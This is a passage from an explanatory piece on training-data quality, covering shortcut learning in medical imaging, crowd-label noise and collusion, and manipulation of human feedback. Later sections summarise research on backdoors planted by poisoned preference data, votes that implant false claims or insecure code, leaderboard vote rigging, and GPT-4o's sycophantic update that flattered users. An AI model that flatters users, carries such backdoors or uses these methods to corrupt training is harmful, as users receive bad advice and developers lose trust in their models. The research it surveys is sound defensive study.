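Some researchers still train on the 2020 collections. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, from March 2026, used Cohen's collection and the Radiography Database, among other sources. It removed children's images and the duplicates it found, but some images had no patient identifiers, so the same patient may appear on both sides of the split.

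Larger collections from before the pandemic have their own problems. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven types of image network on each of four large X-ray datasets and tested them on all four. The table shows the AUC of one type, DenseNet161, averaged over six labels such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart.

| Trained on | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | PadChest | ChestX-ray14 |
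|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | **0.879** | 0.501 | 0.490 | 0.478 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 0.561 | **0.848** | 0.766 | 0.550 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.578 | 0.646 | **0.944** | 0.814 |
| ChestX-ray14 (Maryland) | 0.652 | 0.516 | 0.723 | **0.921** |

Each model did well on its own dataset, but the Boston model was no better than guessing on any other. The models may have learned patterns that hold only in their own datasets, but they can't have learned to treat one hospital as a sign of disease, because each trained on a single dataset. One such pattern appears in ChestX-ray14, where 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, according to an analysis that Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues cite. A model can detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and then miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

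The results are also erratic, which makes them hard to explain by differences between hospitals alone. ResNet101, also trained on the Boston data, scored 0.860 on the Spanish images, while DenseNet161 scored 0.490. Rafferty and Rajan trained each network only once per dataset, so some of the drop in performance may be due to chance or to details of the training.

Models pretrained on much larger sets of medical images still record where an image came from. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) examined the numbers that such models use to describe an X-ray. From those numbers alone, a simple linear classifier correctly picked the scanner's manufacturer from 15 options 86% of the time, and the institution from 37 options 47% of the time. Guessing the institution at random would be right about 3% of the time. Any diagnostic model built on these numbers could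 therefore use information about the source, but the result doesn't show whether it does.

*RoentMod* (2025) tested more directly whether models use shortcuts, by editing healthy X-rays to add a single disease. In every model tested, including two large pretrained ones, this also changed the predictions for other diseases. For instance, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted chance of a hernia. These shortcuts involve links between diseases rather than differences between hospitals, and the editing may have altered more than the researchers intended, but newer models clearly still use shortcuts.

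### Testing elsewhere and balancing the sources

Testing on a source absent from training would have exposed the typeface rule at once. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues recommended holding back all the images from one continent for such a test. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) reports a test in Thailand of a model whose average AUC was 0.994 on data like its training data and 0.970 on 5,992 cases from 13 other hospitals. At those hospitals, the model still missed 18% of the disease findings, including 33% of the cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Because it ranked patients well, much of the problem may have been that the original alarm threshold was too high for the new hospitals. Each hospital would need to check the threshold on its own patients.

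A model that does well on X-rays from new hospitals may still rely on a shortcut that works at all of them. Patients too ill to stand usually have their X-ray taken from the front, while those who can stand have it taken from behind. A model that recognises the direction can therefore guess who is seriously ill at almost any hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that models could recognise both the direction and the patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals, so they recommend examining what a model relies on as well as testing it on X-rays from elsewhere. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* suggests that an imaging specialist on the team might have anticipated the problem.

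Balancing the diagnoses within each source stops the shortcut from improving accuracy during training. In the example with hospitals A and B, a builder could keep 10 images with COVID-19 and 10 without from each hospital. The "which hospital" rule would then fall from 90% to 50% accuracy during training, but the builder would have discarded 160 of the 200 images. The builder could instead keep every image and count each of the 20 with their hospital's rarer diagnosis nine times, though the model would then depend heavily on those 20. Neither method works when a hospital supplies only one diagnosis, as in the first dataset that DeGrave and colleagues built.

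The same limit applies to methods that remove information about the source. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) removed hospital information from pretrained models that read tissue slides. For two of them, the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.96 to 0.51, while diagnostic accuracy mostly held up or improved. But if every image from one hospital shows disease and no image from another does, removing the information that identifies the hospital also removes the information needed for diagnosis.

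Splitting by patient, holding back a hospital and balancing the diagnoses all depend on knowing which hospital and patient each image came from. Careful collection seems to help as well. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three was the Spanish COVID-19 collection that DeGrave and colleagues had combined with older images, so merging a sound collection with another can still make the data misleading.

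### When pooling hospitals helps

In a breast-screening experiment, adding data from other sources made a model less accurate. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, started with a model trained on screening images from Newfoundland and Labrador, which had an AUC of 0.737. They then added abnormal cases from a Chinese collection, a collection of scanned American films, or both. On the same Canadian test images, the AUC fell to 0.644 with the Chinese cases, 0.640 with the American ones and 0.620 with both. With the alarm threshold unchanged, the share of suspicious images that the model caught fell from 66% to between 53% and 55%.

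All the normal images still came from Canada, so any image that looked like it came from elsewhere was abnormal. A separate test identified the source almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, even though the researchers had prepared all the images in the same way. They trained only the last layer of the network, and a model trained throughout might perform better. They couldn't add normal images from the other two sources because those collections had none.

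Pooling has worked much better with ordinary hospital archives. The review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes a model that Anderson and colleagues trained on 341,355 X-ray examinations from 15 US hospitals and clinics. On 20,000 new examinations, it performed about as well as expert readers. This shows that pooling need not ruin a model, but not how much it helped, because the review doesn't report how well a model trained at just one of those hospitals would have done. The Thai model shows that data from a single institution can sometimes carry over well too. Pooling did help in Konstantinov and Lampert's animal test, where the photographs were grouped at random, so a photograph's source gave no clue to the correct answer.

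## Crowd workers who label data

A hospital X-ray usually comes with a doctor's diagnosis, which can serve as its label. But most photographs, sentences and recordings have no label, so model builders pay people to add one. They post small tasks on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or Prolific, where a worker reads short instructions, looks at an item, picks or types an answer and collects a small payment. Builders can filter workers by how often earlier customers approved their work, but seldom know who they are. Workers paid by the task also earn more by hurrying, and some of their answers are bound to be wrong. Wrong labels on training or test examples are called label noise, whatever their cause.

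### Five votes on one photograph

Because individuals make mistakes, builders commonly send each item to several workers and take the majority answer. Take a yes-or-no question and five workers who are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 0.942

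Five workers together are therefore right 94.2% of the time, for five times the price of one. Two more workers would raise this only to 96.7%.

If two of the five workers agree in advance to give the wrong answer, the majority is right only when the other three are all right, which happens 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. The two colluders need only one of the honest workers to make a mistake to win the vote. A minority of bad thermometers could not move the median far because the good thermometers all read 20, but honest workers sometimes give wrong answers.

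Random assignment from a large pool of workers makes such pairs rarer. If a tenth of the workers collude, about 8% of items go to two or more of them, and the majority is right on 86.2% of items overall. This protection depends on each account belonging to a different person. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for AI training work, including accounts at Outlier, a platform owned by the labelling company Scale AI. Someone who bought several accounts could vote more than once on the same item.

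### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote counts a careful worker and a careless one equally. Builders could weight the workers by accuracy if they knew the right answers, but then they wouldn't need the workers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way round this for patient records, where several observers may disagree and the truth is unavailable. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a modern version, sets out the two steps that the method repeats. In full, it works like this:

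1. Guess the answer to each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and estimate each worker's error rates, meaning how often the worker gives each answer when the truth is tiger, when it is cheetah, and so on.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more influence to workers with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that the true answer is c is proportional to

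(how common c is) × (chance that worker 1 would give their answer if c were true) × (the same for worker 2) × …

Separate error rates for each label are useful because people's mistakes are often lopsided. A worker might call 30% of tigers "cheetah" but only 2% of cheetahs "tiger". When this worker answers "tiger", the odds of a tiger go up by a factor of 35 (0.70/0.02). When the worker answers "cheetah", the odds of a cheetah go up by a factor of only about 3.3 (0.98/0.30). The method can even use the answers of a worker who misread the instructions and always swaps the two labels, and it ignores a worker whose answers are unrelated to the picture.

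A simplified version gives each worker a single accuracy, a, and a voting weight of ln(a/(1 − a)). A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one worker of the first kind outvotes five of the second. *Deep learning from crowds* describes how Ipeirotis and colleagues (2010) reduced the error rates to one quality score per worker so that builders could drop the worst workers.

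The product in step 3 is valid only if workers make their mistakes independently. Colluders don't, so the method can reward them. Suppose five workers label the same ten photographs. Anna, Ben and Carla are honest, and each mislabels two of the first nine, but no two of them mislabel the same photograph. Dan and Eve label the first nine correctly and agree to mislabel the tenth.

| | Anna, Ben and Carla (each) | Dan and Eve (each) |
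|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Estimated accuracy after the majority vote | 80% | 90% |
| Voting weight | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| Total weight on photograph 10 | 4.16 for the right answer | 4.39 for the wrong answer |
| Estimated accuracy after photograph 10 changes | 70% | 100% |

The majority vote gets all ten photographs right, the last by three votes to two. Reweighting then reverses the answer to the tenth, so it does worse here than counting votes. In the next round, Dan and Eve seem to have made no mistakes and the honest workers look worse than they are. Further rounds change nothing. The pair would override the honest workers in this way whenever its estimated accuracy was above 8/9, so it could lie about roughly one photograph in nine and still succeed.

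### Fake workers who earn trust

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, tested this weakness on tasks with numerical answers. They attacked two methods that resemble Dawid and Skene's. CRH takes a weighted average of the answers to each task, gives more weight to the workers whose answers are closest to the averages, and repeats. GTM does much the same, using an estimate of how widely each worker's answers scatter.

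They used three datasets:

- Synthetic: 50,000 computer-generated answers from 500 simulated workers about 4,000 items
- Emotion: 7,000 ratings by 38 workers of how strongly 700 texts express an emotion such as surprise, from −100 to 100
- Weather: 936,989 temperature forecasts for 88 US cities, in which 152 forecast sources play the part of workers

The researchers added fake workers and targeted a few dozen to a few hundred items. The fake answers always stayed within the range of the honest ones, so a filter for extreme values would not have removed them. Where a fake worker had little chance of shifting the result, it answered much as the honest majority did, which raised its weight on the other targets. When a fifth of the workers were fake, the fake workers ended up with higher weights than the honest ones.

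On the Emotion data, a 10% share of fake workers under CRH produced an average error of 93.69. Fang and colleagues square the distances, so the typical shift is about 9.7 points on a scale from −100 to 100. That is a lot for so few fake workers. By the paper's formula, four fake workers joined the 38 real ones, and one fake worker and ten honest ones rated each targeted text.

The figure assumes an attacker who knows the method and every honest worker's answers. That much knowledge is plausible for public weather data but much less so for a labelling platform, where workers don't normally see each other's answers. Fang and colleagues also tested attackers who saw only some of the honest answers, and these attackers did less damage the fewer answers they saw.

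They tried two defences. The first sorts the answers to an item by size, splits them into four or five groups, and takes the median of the groups' weighted averages. If eight equally weighted workers answer 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 80 and 80, the plain mean is 31.25. Split into four groups, the answers average 11, 15, 19 and 80. The median of these averages is 17, close to the mean of the six lower answers, which is 15.

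The second defence removes the workers whose absence would change the results most. It reduced the damage further, but it requires the builder to know that an attack is under way and how many workers are fake, which a real builder wouldn't. Neither defence worked well when a large share of the workers were fake. With 30% fake workers on the Weather data, the first defence still left a squared error of 14.57, equivalent to an error of about 3.8 degrees.

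All of this damage is to the combined answers. Fang and colleagues didn't train a model on them, so the study doesn't show how much worse a model would have become.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Honest mistakes are far better documented than collusion, and they turn up even in the tests that researchers use to compare models. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten of the most widely used test sets. Software flagged items whose label contradicted a model's confident prediction. Five MTurk workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it, and about half of the labels they reviewed were wrong by this standard.

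| Test set | Contents | Items | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10,000 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 10,000 | 0.54% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 7,532 | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 20,371 | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 29,780 | 1.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 25,000 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 9,996,437 | 3.90% |
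| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 50,000 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 10,000 | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | quick sketches | 50,426,266 | 10.12% |

The average share of wrong labels is 3.3%. On a test with that many errors, a model that answered everything correctly would score only 96.7%, and any model that scored higher would have to reproduce some of the wrong labels.

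These are minimum figures, because people checked only what the software flagged. Experts later reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet photographs and objected to 16% of the labels, which would bring the total for ImageNet to nearly 20%. But more than half of those objections were to photographs showing two of the listed objects, so both labels were right. Only 3.2% of the unflagged photographs had a plainly wrong label and an obvious correct one.

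On the full tests, the mistakes did not lead researchers to prefer the wrong models. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on ImageNet and 13 on CIFAR-10, and correcting the labels left the rankings essentially unchanged. On the mislabelled ImageNet photographs alone, correcting the labels nearly reversed the rankings. NASNet, a large model, fell from first of 34 to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

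They favour the explanation that large models are good enough to learn the labellers' habits. If people regularly call a certain kind of tiger a cheetah, a powerful model learns this from the training data and is marked correct for it in the test. A weaker model misses the pattern and calls the animal a tiger.

Part of the reversal probably comes from how the photographs were chosen, though. The software that flagged the ImageNet photographs relied on ResNet-50, and a label counted as correctable only when the workers preferred the software's suggestion. Models similar to ResNet-50 therefore had an advantage on these photographs, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second.

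Enough wrong labels in a test set can make the worse model score higher. After the researchers removed disputed photographs from the ImageNet test set, 2.9% of the remaining labels were wrong and had a clear correction. They then raised this share step by step by discarding correctly labelled photographs. At about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, while the original labels still favoured ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, an increase of five percentage points reversed the ranking of a similar pair. A company's own hastily labelled test set could easily contain that many errors, and the company could not detect them from the scores.

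### Spam in work meant for experts

Companies that train chatbots now also pay for longer work, such as written answers and explanations, and often ask for people with degrees in the subject. This work is harder to check by vote because no two people write the same explanation.

In 2025 Inc. magazine reported on internal documents from Scale AI, which supplied data-labelling work to Google. According to Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, the documents describe how spammers overran a programme called Bulba Experts between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". A former manager said that nobody verified the workers' degrees and that the company once moved 800 spammers into the manager's team. Many spammers were paid anyway, and some who were caught came back through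 a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from. Supervisors were also advised to run entries through a tool that tries to detect ChatGPT's writing.

A Scale AI spokesperson called the report full of inaccuracies and said the company had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Both accounts could be partly true, since safeguards can catch much of the spam and still let some through. The documents are good evidence that the spam existed, but they don't show how much reached Google, and nobody has measured an effect on Google's models. Landymore wonders whether the spam explains the errors in Google's AI search summaries, but offers no evidence.

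Catching spammers can also hurt honest workers. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports on spreadsheets, open to anyone with the link, in which Scale AI listed contractors under labels such as "cheating". Other spreadsheets listed people the company had "mistakenly banned".

### Workers who ask a chatbot

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, described Mechanical Turk (MTurk) as "artificial artificial intelligence" because people did the work that customers sent to a computer. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) investigated how many of these workers were now using AI to do their tasks. They paid MTurk workers a dollar each to summarise the abstracts of medical papers, which is tedious for a person but easy for ChatGPT.

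To tell the two apart, they trained a detector on summaries that people had written for a study before ChatGPT and on summaries that ChatGPT wrote for the same task. It was 99% accurate on examples held back from training. It attributed 21 of 46 new summaries to a language model at the usual threshold and 15 at a very strict one, which gives the published range of 33% to 46%. It also classified all five summaries that workers typed without pasting anything as human, which supports its accuracy. With so few summaries, though, the true share written by a language model could be anywhere from about 20% to 61%.

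A larger study on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), followed within weeks. The detector estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used a language model. The researchers then divided 720 more workers into nine groups to test ways of discouraging this. Asking workers directly not to use a language model and showing the text as an image, which can't be copied, cut the estimate from 27.6% with no measures to 15.9%. Asking for a summary "in your own words" had almost no effect.

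The newer figures vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They suspected language-model use by anyone who copied the questions and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. These criteria applied to 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. These were opinion surveys, so the share among people who label photographs may be quite different. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them were not separate people.

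The problem also affects the largest AI companies. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. Tech Times' *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) says that the agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit their work for AI use.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 academic researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowds. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers from language models. Most of the 44 removed these answers, but 13.6% left them in the data without marking them. The real share of affected projects may be higher, because researchers with more than five years' experience noticed such answers more often. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI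 to fill in the survey.

### Is a chatbot's label worse?

A worker who secretly uses a language model may well deliver a better label. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers coded texts from published research, and they agreed with the original human coders less than language models did. Veselovsky and colleagues found that summaries suspected of being machine-written preserved 40% of the essential keywords, compared with 31% for human-written ones. Asking workers directly not to use a language model also made the remaining human summaries slightly worse.

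Workers who use a chatbot can make a majority vote less accurate because the machine's answers resemble one another. If three of the five workers in the earlier example, who are each right 80% of the time, paste the question into the same chatbot, which is right 90% of the time, those three always agree and form the majority. The result is then right 90% of the time instead of 94.2%, even though three of the workers have become more accurate. The builder pays five people but always gets the chatbot's answer, including its mistakes. Dawid and Skene's method would make this worse by rating the three as perfect.

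A builder who pays crowd workers for opinions or creative writing wants variety. Veselovsky and colleagues found that machine summaries were more alike than human ones, scoring 45.6 on a measure of sameness against 27.1. In Xu and Malkin's survey, about 30% of the human answers to a question about drone data asked for the operator to delete it, compared with 11% of the suspected machine answers. A model trained on the suspected machine answers would learn a distorted picture of what people want. Veselovsky and colleagues warn that such data could degrade later models, but they didn't train one to test this.

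### When wrong labels spoil the model

The surveys of workers and the reports on Scale AI count bad answers but don't measure how those answers affect a model. A model can still learn the right labels from data with a surprising number of mistakes if the mistakes are scattered. If careless workers label 100 similar photographs of tigers and get 30 wrong, some as lions, some as zebras and some as sofas, "tiger" is still by far the most common label, and a model that learns the general pattern will get it right. But if the workers all make the same mistake and label 60 of the photographs "cheetah", the model will learn to classify tigers as cheetahs.

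Konstantinov and Lampert measured this in trained models and found that identical wrong labels did far more harm than shuffled ones. Northcutt and colleagues' results are weaker evidence for the same point, because NASNet could hardly have matched so many wrong test labels unless its training labels contained the same kinds of mistake.

The number of wrong labels is a poor measure of how much they harm a model. Gibberish from hundreds of unrelated spammers may do less harm than neat answers from one chatbot, because the gibberish is easier to remove and its errors are scattered.

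### Questions with known answers

The usual defence is to mix in a small set of questions to which the builder already knows the answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used four such questions, chosen from examples on which earlier labellers had agreed strongly. One was a quotation in which someone urges their children to have the grandchildren vaccinated, which clearly belongs under the heading of family and friends.

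Four questions aren't many. If each has two possible answers, one random clicker in 16 gets them all right. Longer tests are better, though any pass mark involves a trade-off:

| Test | Random clickers who pass | Honest workers (80% accurate) who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 4 questions, all correct | 6% | 41% |
| 10 questions, at least 7 correct | 17% | 88% |
| 10 questions, at least 8 correct | 5% | 68% |
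| 20 questions, at least 14 correct | 6% | 91% |

The honest workers in the table are also 80% accurate on the test questions. Builders choose easy questions because nearly all honest workers would pass. But an easy test doesn't show how someone handles hard items, and *Observational Equivalence* found that crowd workers disagree with one another most on ambiguous texts.

Xu and Malkin gave their easy reading-comprehension question to three current models, and all three answered it correctly. Yet only 67% of the suspected AI users got it right, compared with 91% of everyone else. Xu and Malkin think these people had a chatbot write the long answers and clicked through the rest themselves, and conclude that such questions still work.

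That conclusion needs some caution, because suspected AI use was closely tied to platform. By the published percentages, 41 of the 46 suspected users came from MTurk, and 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific. The question may have separated careless MTurk participants from careful Prolific ones, whether or not they used AI.

Odd, open-ended questions seem promising for now as a way to detect workers who use AI. Asked for the shape of a red ball, most people wrote "round" or "circle", while 80% of the suspected AI users wrote "sphere" or "spherical". Sixteen of the 46 suspected users wanted to have dinner with a scientist, six of them with Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 participants. A worker could easily avoid detection by telling the chatbot to answer briefly and casually.

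Preventing workers from copying and pasting can backfire. When Xu and Malkin did this on MTurk, they could attribute at least 27.5% of the responses to AI, compared with 83.7% earlier. But 29.4% of the responses were now useless, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. The block also removed the copy-and-paste record that had made AI use easy to spot, so the 27.5% and 83.7% figures aren't strictly comparable.

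Test questions with known answers are least effective against people like Dan and Eve, who would get full marks on a test made from the first nine photographs. Even if the questions were drawn at random from all the photographs, the test would put their accuracy at 90% and the honest workers' at 80%. A builder who dropped the lowest scorers would then drop the honest workers, Anna, Ben and Carla.

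Comparing workers' wrong answers works better than counting them. If two workers make mistakes independently and each gets 10% of the items wrong, both should be wrong on about 1% of them. If Dan and Eve lied about the same tenth of the photographs, 100 checked photographs would contain about ten shared mistakes instead of about one. The comparison needs more known answers than most builders collect, and it would also flag two honest people who find the same photographs hard or use the same chatbot.

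Model builders with a small budget for checking labels can spend it on the items most likely to be wrong. In Northcutt and colleagues' expert review, ImageNet photographs whose labels clashed with a model's prediction were 2.6 times as likely to be mislabelled as those whose labels didn't. MTurk workers who spent five seconds on each of the flagged photographs found errors in 42% of them, and experts who spent over a minute on each found errors in 41%. The two groups sometimes disagreed about the right replacement label, but the workers' quicker check was almost as good for deciding which labels to review again.

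## User ratings that change a chatbot

Many of the people who rate a chatbot's answers are unpaid, unlike the crowd workers who label data. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and OpenAI uses the clicks to train new versions and to help decide whether to release them.

### From a rating to a habit

Chatbots learn from ratings mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, divide it into four stages:

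1. Builders take a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, here conversations.
2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give every answer a score.
4. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

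In the fourth stage, the reward model scores the answers in place of the raters. If it has learned a bias from their ratings, it applies that bias to every new answer.

The reward model's scores have to fit this formula:

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose 60% of people prefer a flattering answer to a candid one. The flattering answer's score then ends up higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The trained chatbot will flatter people more than 60% of the time, because the fourth stage pushes the score as high as it can, limited only by a penalty, β, for moving away from the model that came out of the first stage. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.41/β). If the two answers were equally likely before and β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and the chatbot flatters people 98% of the time.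 Real training is messier, but it can still turn a modest preference among raters into near-constant flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In one exchange that users shared, it congratulated somebody who had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave a short account on 29 April 2025, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May.

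OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting the model's flattery.

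Training follows the total of all the signals, so a signal can lose its influence even if nobody changes it. Suppose the existing signals put a candid answer 4 points ahead of a flattering one, and three changes each give the flattering answer another 1.5 points. The candid answer still leads by 2.5 points with any one change and by 1 point with any two, but with all three the flattering answer leads by half a point. This would explain how each change could look beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

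This happened without anyone having to cheat. Users can click thumbs-up seconds after reading an answer, long before they find out whether the advice was good, and someone with a poor business plan may sincerely enjoy hearing that it is brilliant. OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The clicks are still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But if most people slightly prefer agreeable answers, collecting more ratings won't remove that bias.

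OpenAI's release tests missed the problem for different reasons. The automated tests generally had good results, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but that trial relied on thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It was therefore unlikely to expose a fault that came partly from the same kind of evidence.

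Only the expert testers, who chat with each model before release, noticed anything. Some said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let such problems block a release, even when the metrics are good.

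The cause is less certain than many retellings suggest. In its "early assessment", OpenAI said that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so in general. Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, the obvious way to measure how much of the flattery it caused. Neither estimates how many people received harmful advice.

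### Ratings meant to do harm

A dishonest rater can have a much more specific aim than flattery. Rando and Tramèr tested a backdoor that would make a chatbot give harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret word. They used a public collection of about 42,500 pairs of answers, in which raters had marked the less harmful answer in each pair. In a small share of the pairs, they added the secret word to the prompt and moved the mark to the other answer. The table shows how often the smaller of their two reward models then gave the safer answer the higher score.

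| Poisoned share of pairs | Without the secret word | With the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Guessing would give 50%, so with only 212 poisoned pairs (0.5%) the reward model favoured the harmful answer when the secret word was present. An ordinary test would not have revealed this, because the scores without the word hardly changed.

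The chatbot itself was harder to corrupt. The backdoor appeared in it only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the pairs, or roughly 2,100. Poisoning 3% was enough if the attacker kept to one topic, such as murder, or if the last stage of training ran twice as long. The chatbot was probably harder to corrupt partly because the attacker can't label the new answers it writes in the fourth stage. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that a method built to cope with raters who often disagree can tolerate a few malicious ones. They considered poisoning 5% probably impractical for an attacker.

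These figures come from older chatbots, versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The researchers assumed that the attacker was one of the paid annotators and that nobody checked the ratings. They warned that checking might be even harder if developers automatically took in feedback from millions of strangers.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who is an ordinary user and can write prompts and vote on the chatbot's answers, but can't write the answers. The attacker gets the chatbot to produce a false statement some of the time and votes for it whenever it appears. They simulated this with 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious, and trained a model with 7 billion parameters directly on the votes, without a separate reward model.

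One false claim described a made-up African animal called a wag. Before training, the model picked the false description over the true statement (that no such animal exists) 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the attacker's prompts. For false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the US stock market, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same. Because the votes had changed the model's parameters, every user would get the altered model.

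Adding honest ratings hardly helped. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The honest ratings were about other subjects, so they did not contradict the attacker's claim.

But a chatbot's choice between two written statements is much easier to influence than what it writes by itself. When Hillel and colleagues asked what a wag was, the model went back to its original answer, even when the attacker had supplied 2,000 of the 5,000 ratings. With 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. DPO, another common training method, produced a much weaker effect even in the multiple-choice test, at about 11%. The paper shows that ratings can change what a model treats as true, but it gives only weak evidence that one user could plant a new "fact" in ordinary conversations.

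Programming was the worrying exception. After 200 malicious ratings, the model left out a basic security check in 60% of the programs it wrote for open-ended requests. The researchers suggest that making a model prefer something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it something new. They tried the attacker's prompts on a commercial model, GPT-5, which produced the attacker's statement 43% of the time. But they trained only openly available models on the malicious ratings, and commercial chatbots may have safeguards that outsiders can't see.

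### Rigging a leaderboard

Votes also influence developers through public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the same formula that reward models use. Developers use the results to evaluate and design models, and a high rank is good publicity.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested how easily an attacker could change the ranking. Hiding the models' names gave little protection, because simple software could detect with more than 95% accuracy whether a chosen model had written an answer. The researchers then added false votes to a copy of about 1.7 million real ones. It took 696 false votes to move the second-placed model to first and 3,127 to move the fifth-placed model there. Near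 the bottom, where models had fewer votes, 381 false votes raised one model by four places.

Collecting the 696 useful votes took an attacker about 45,000 visits to the voting page, because any given model seldom appears in the comparisons. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this that also uses votes on other models.

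Suppose model A has won 75 of 100 contests against model C, and model B has won 80 of 100 against C. A and B have never been compared directly, but B ranks higher because of its better record against C. If someone then casts seven false votes for C over B, B's record falls to 80 wins out of 107, or 74.8%, and A moves ahead of B even though none of the new votes involved A.

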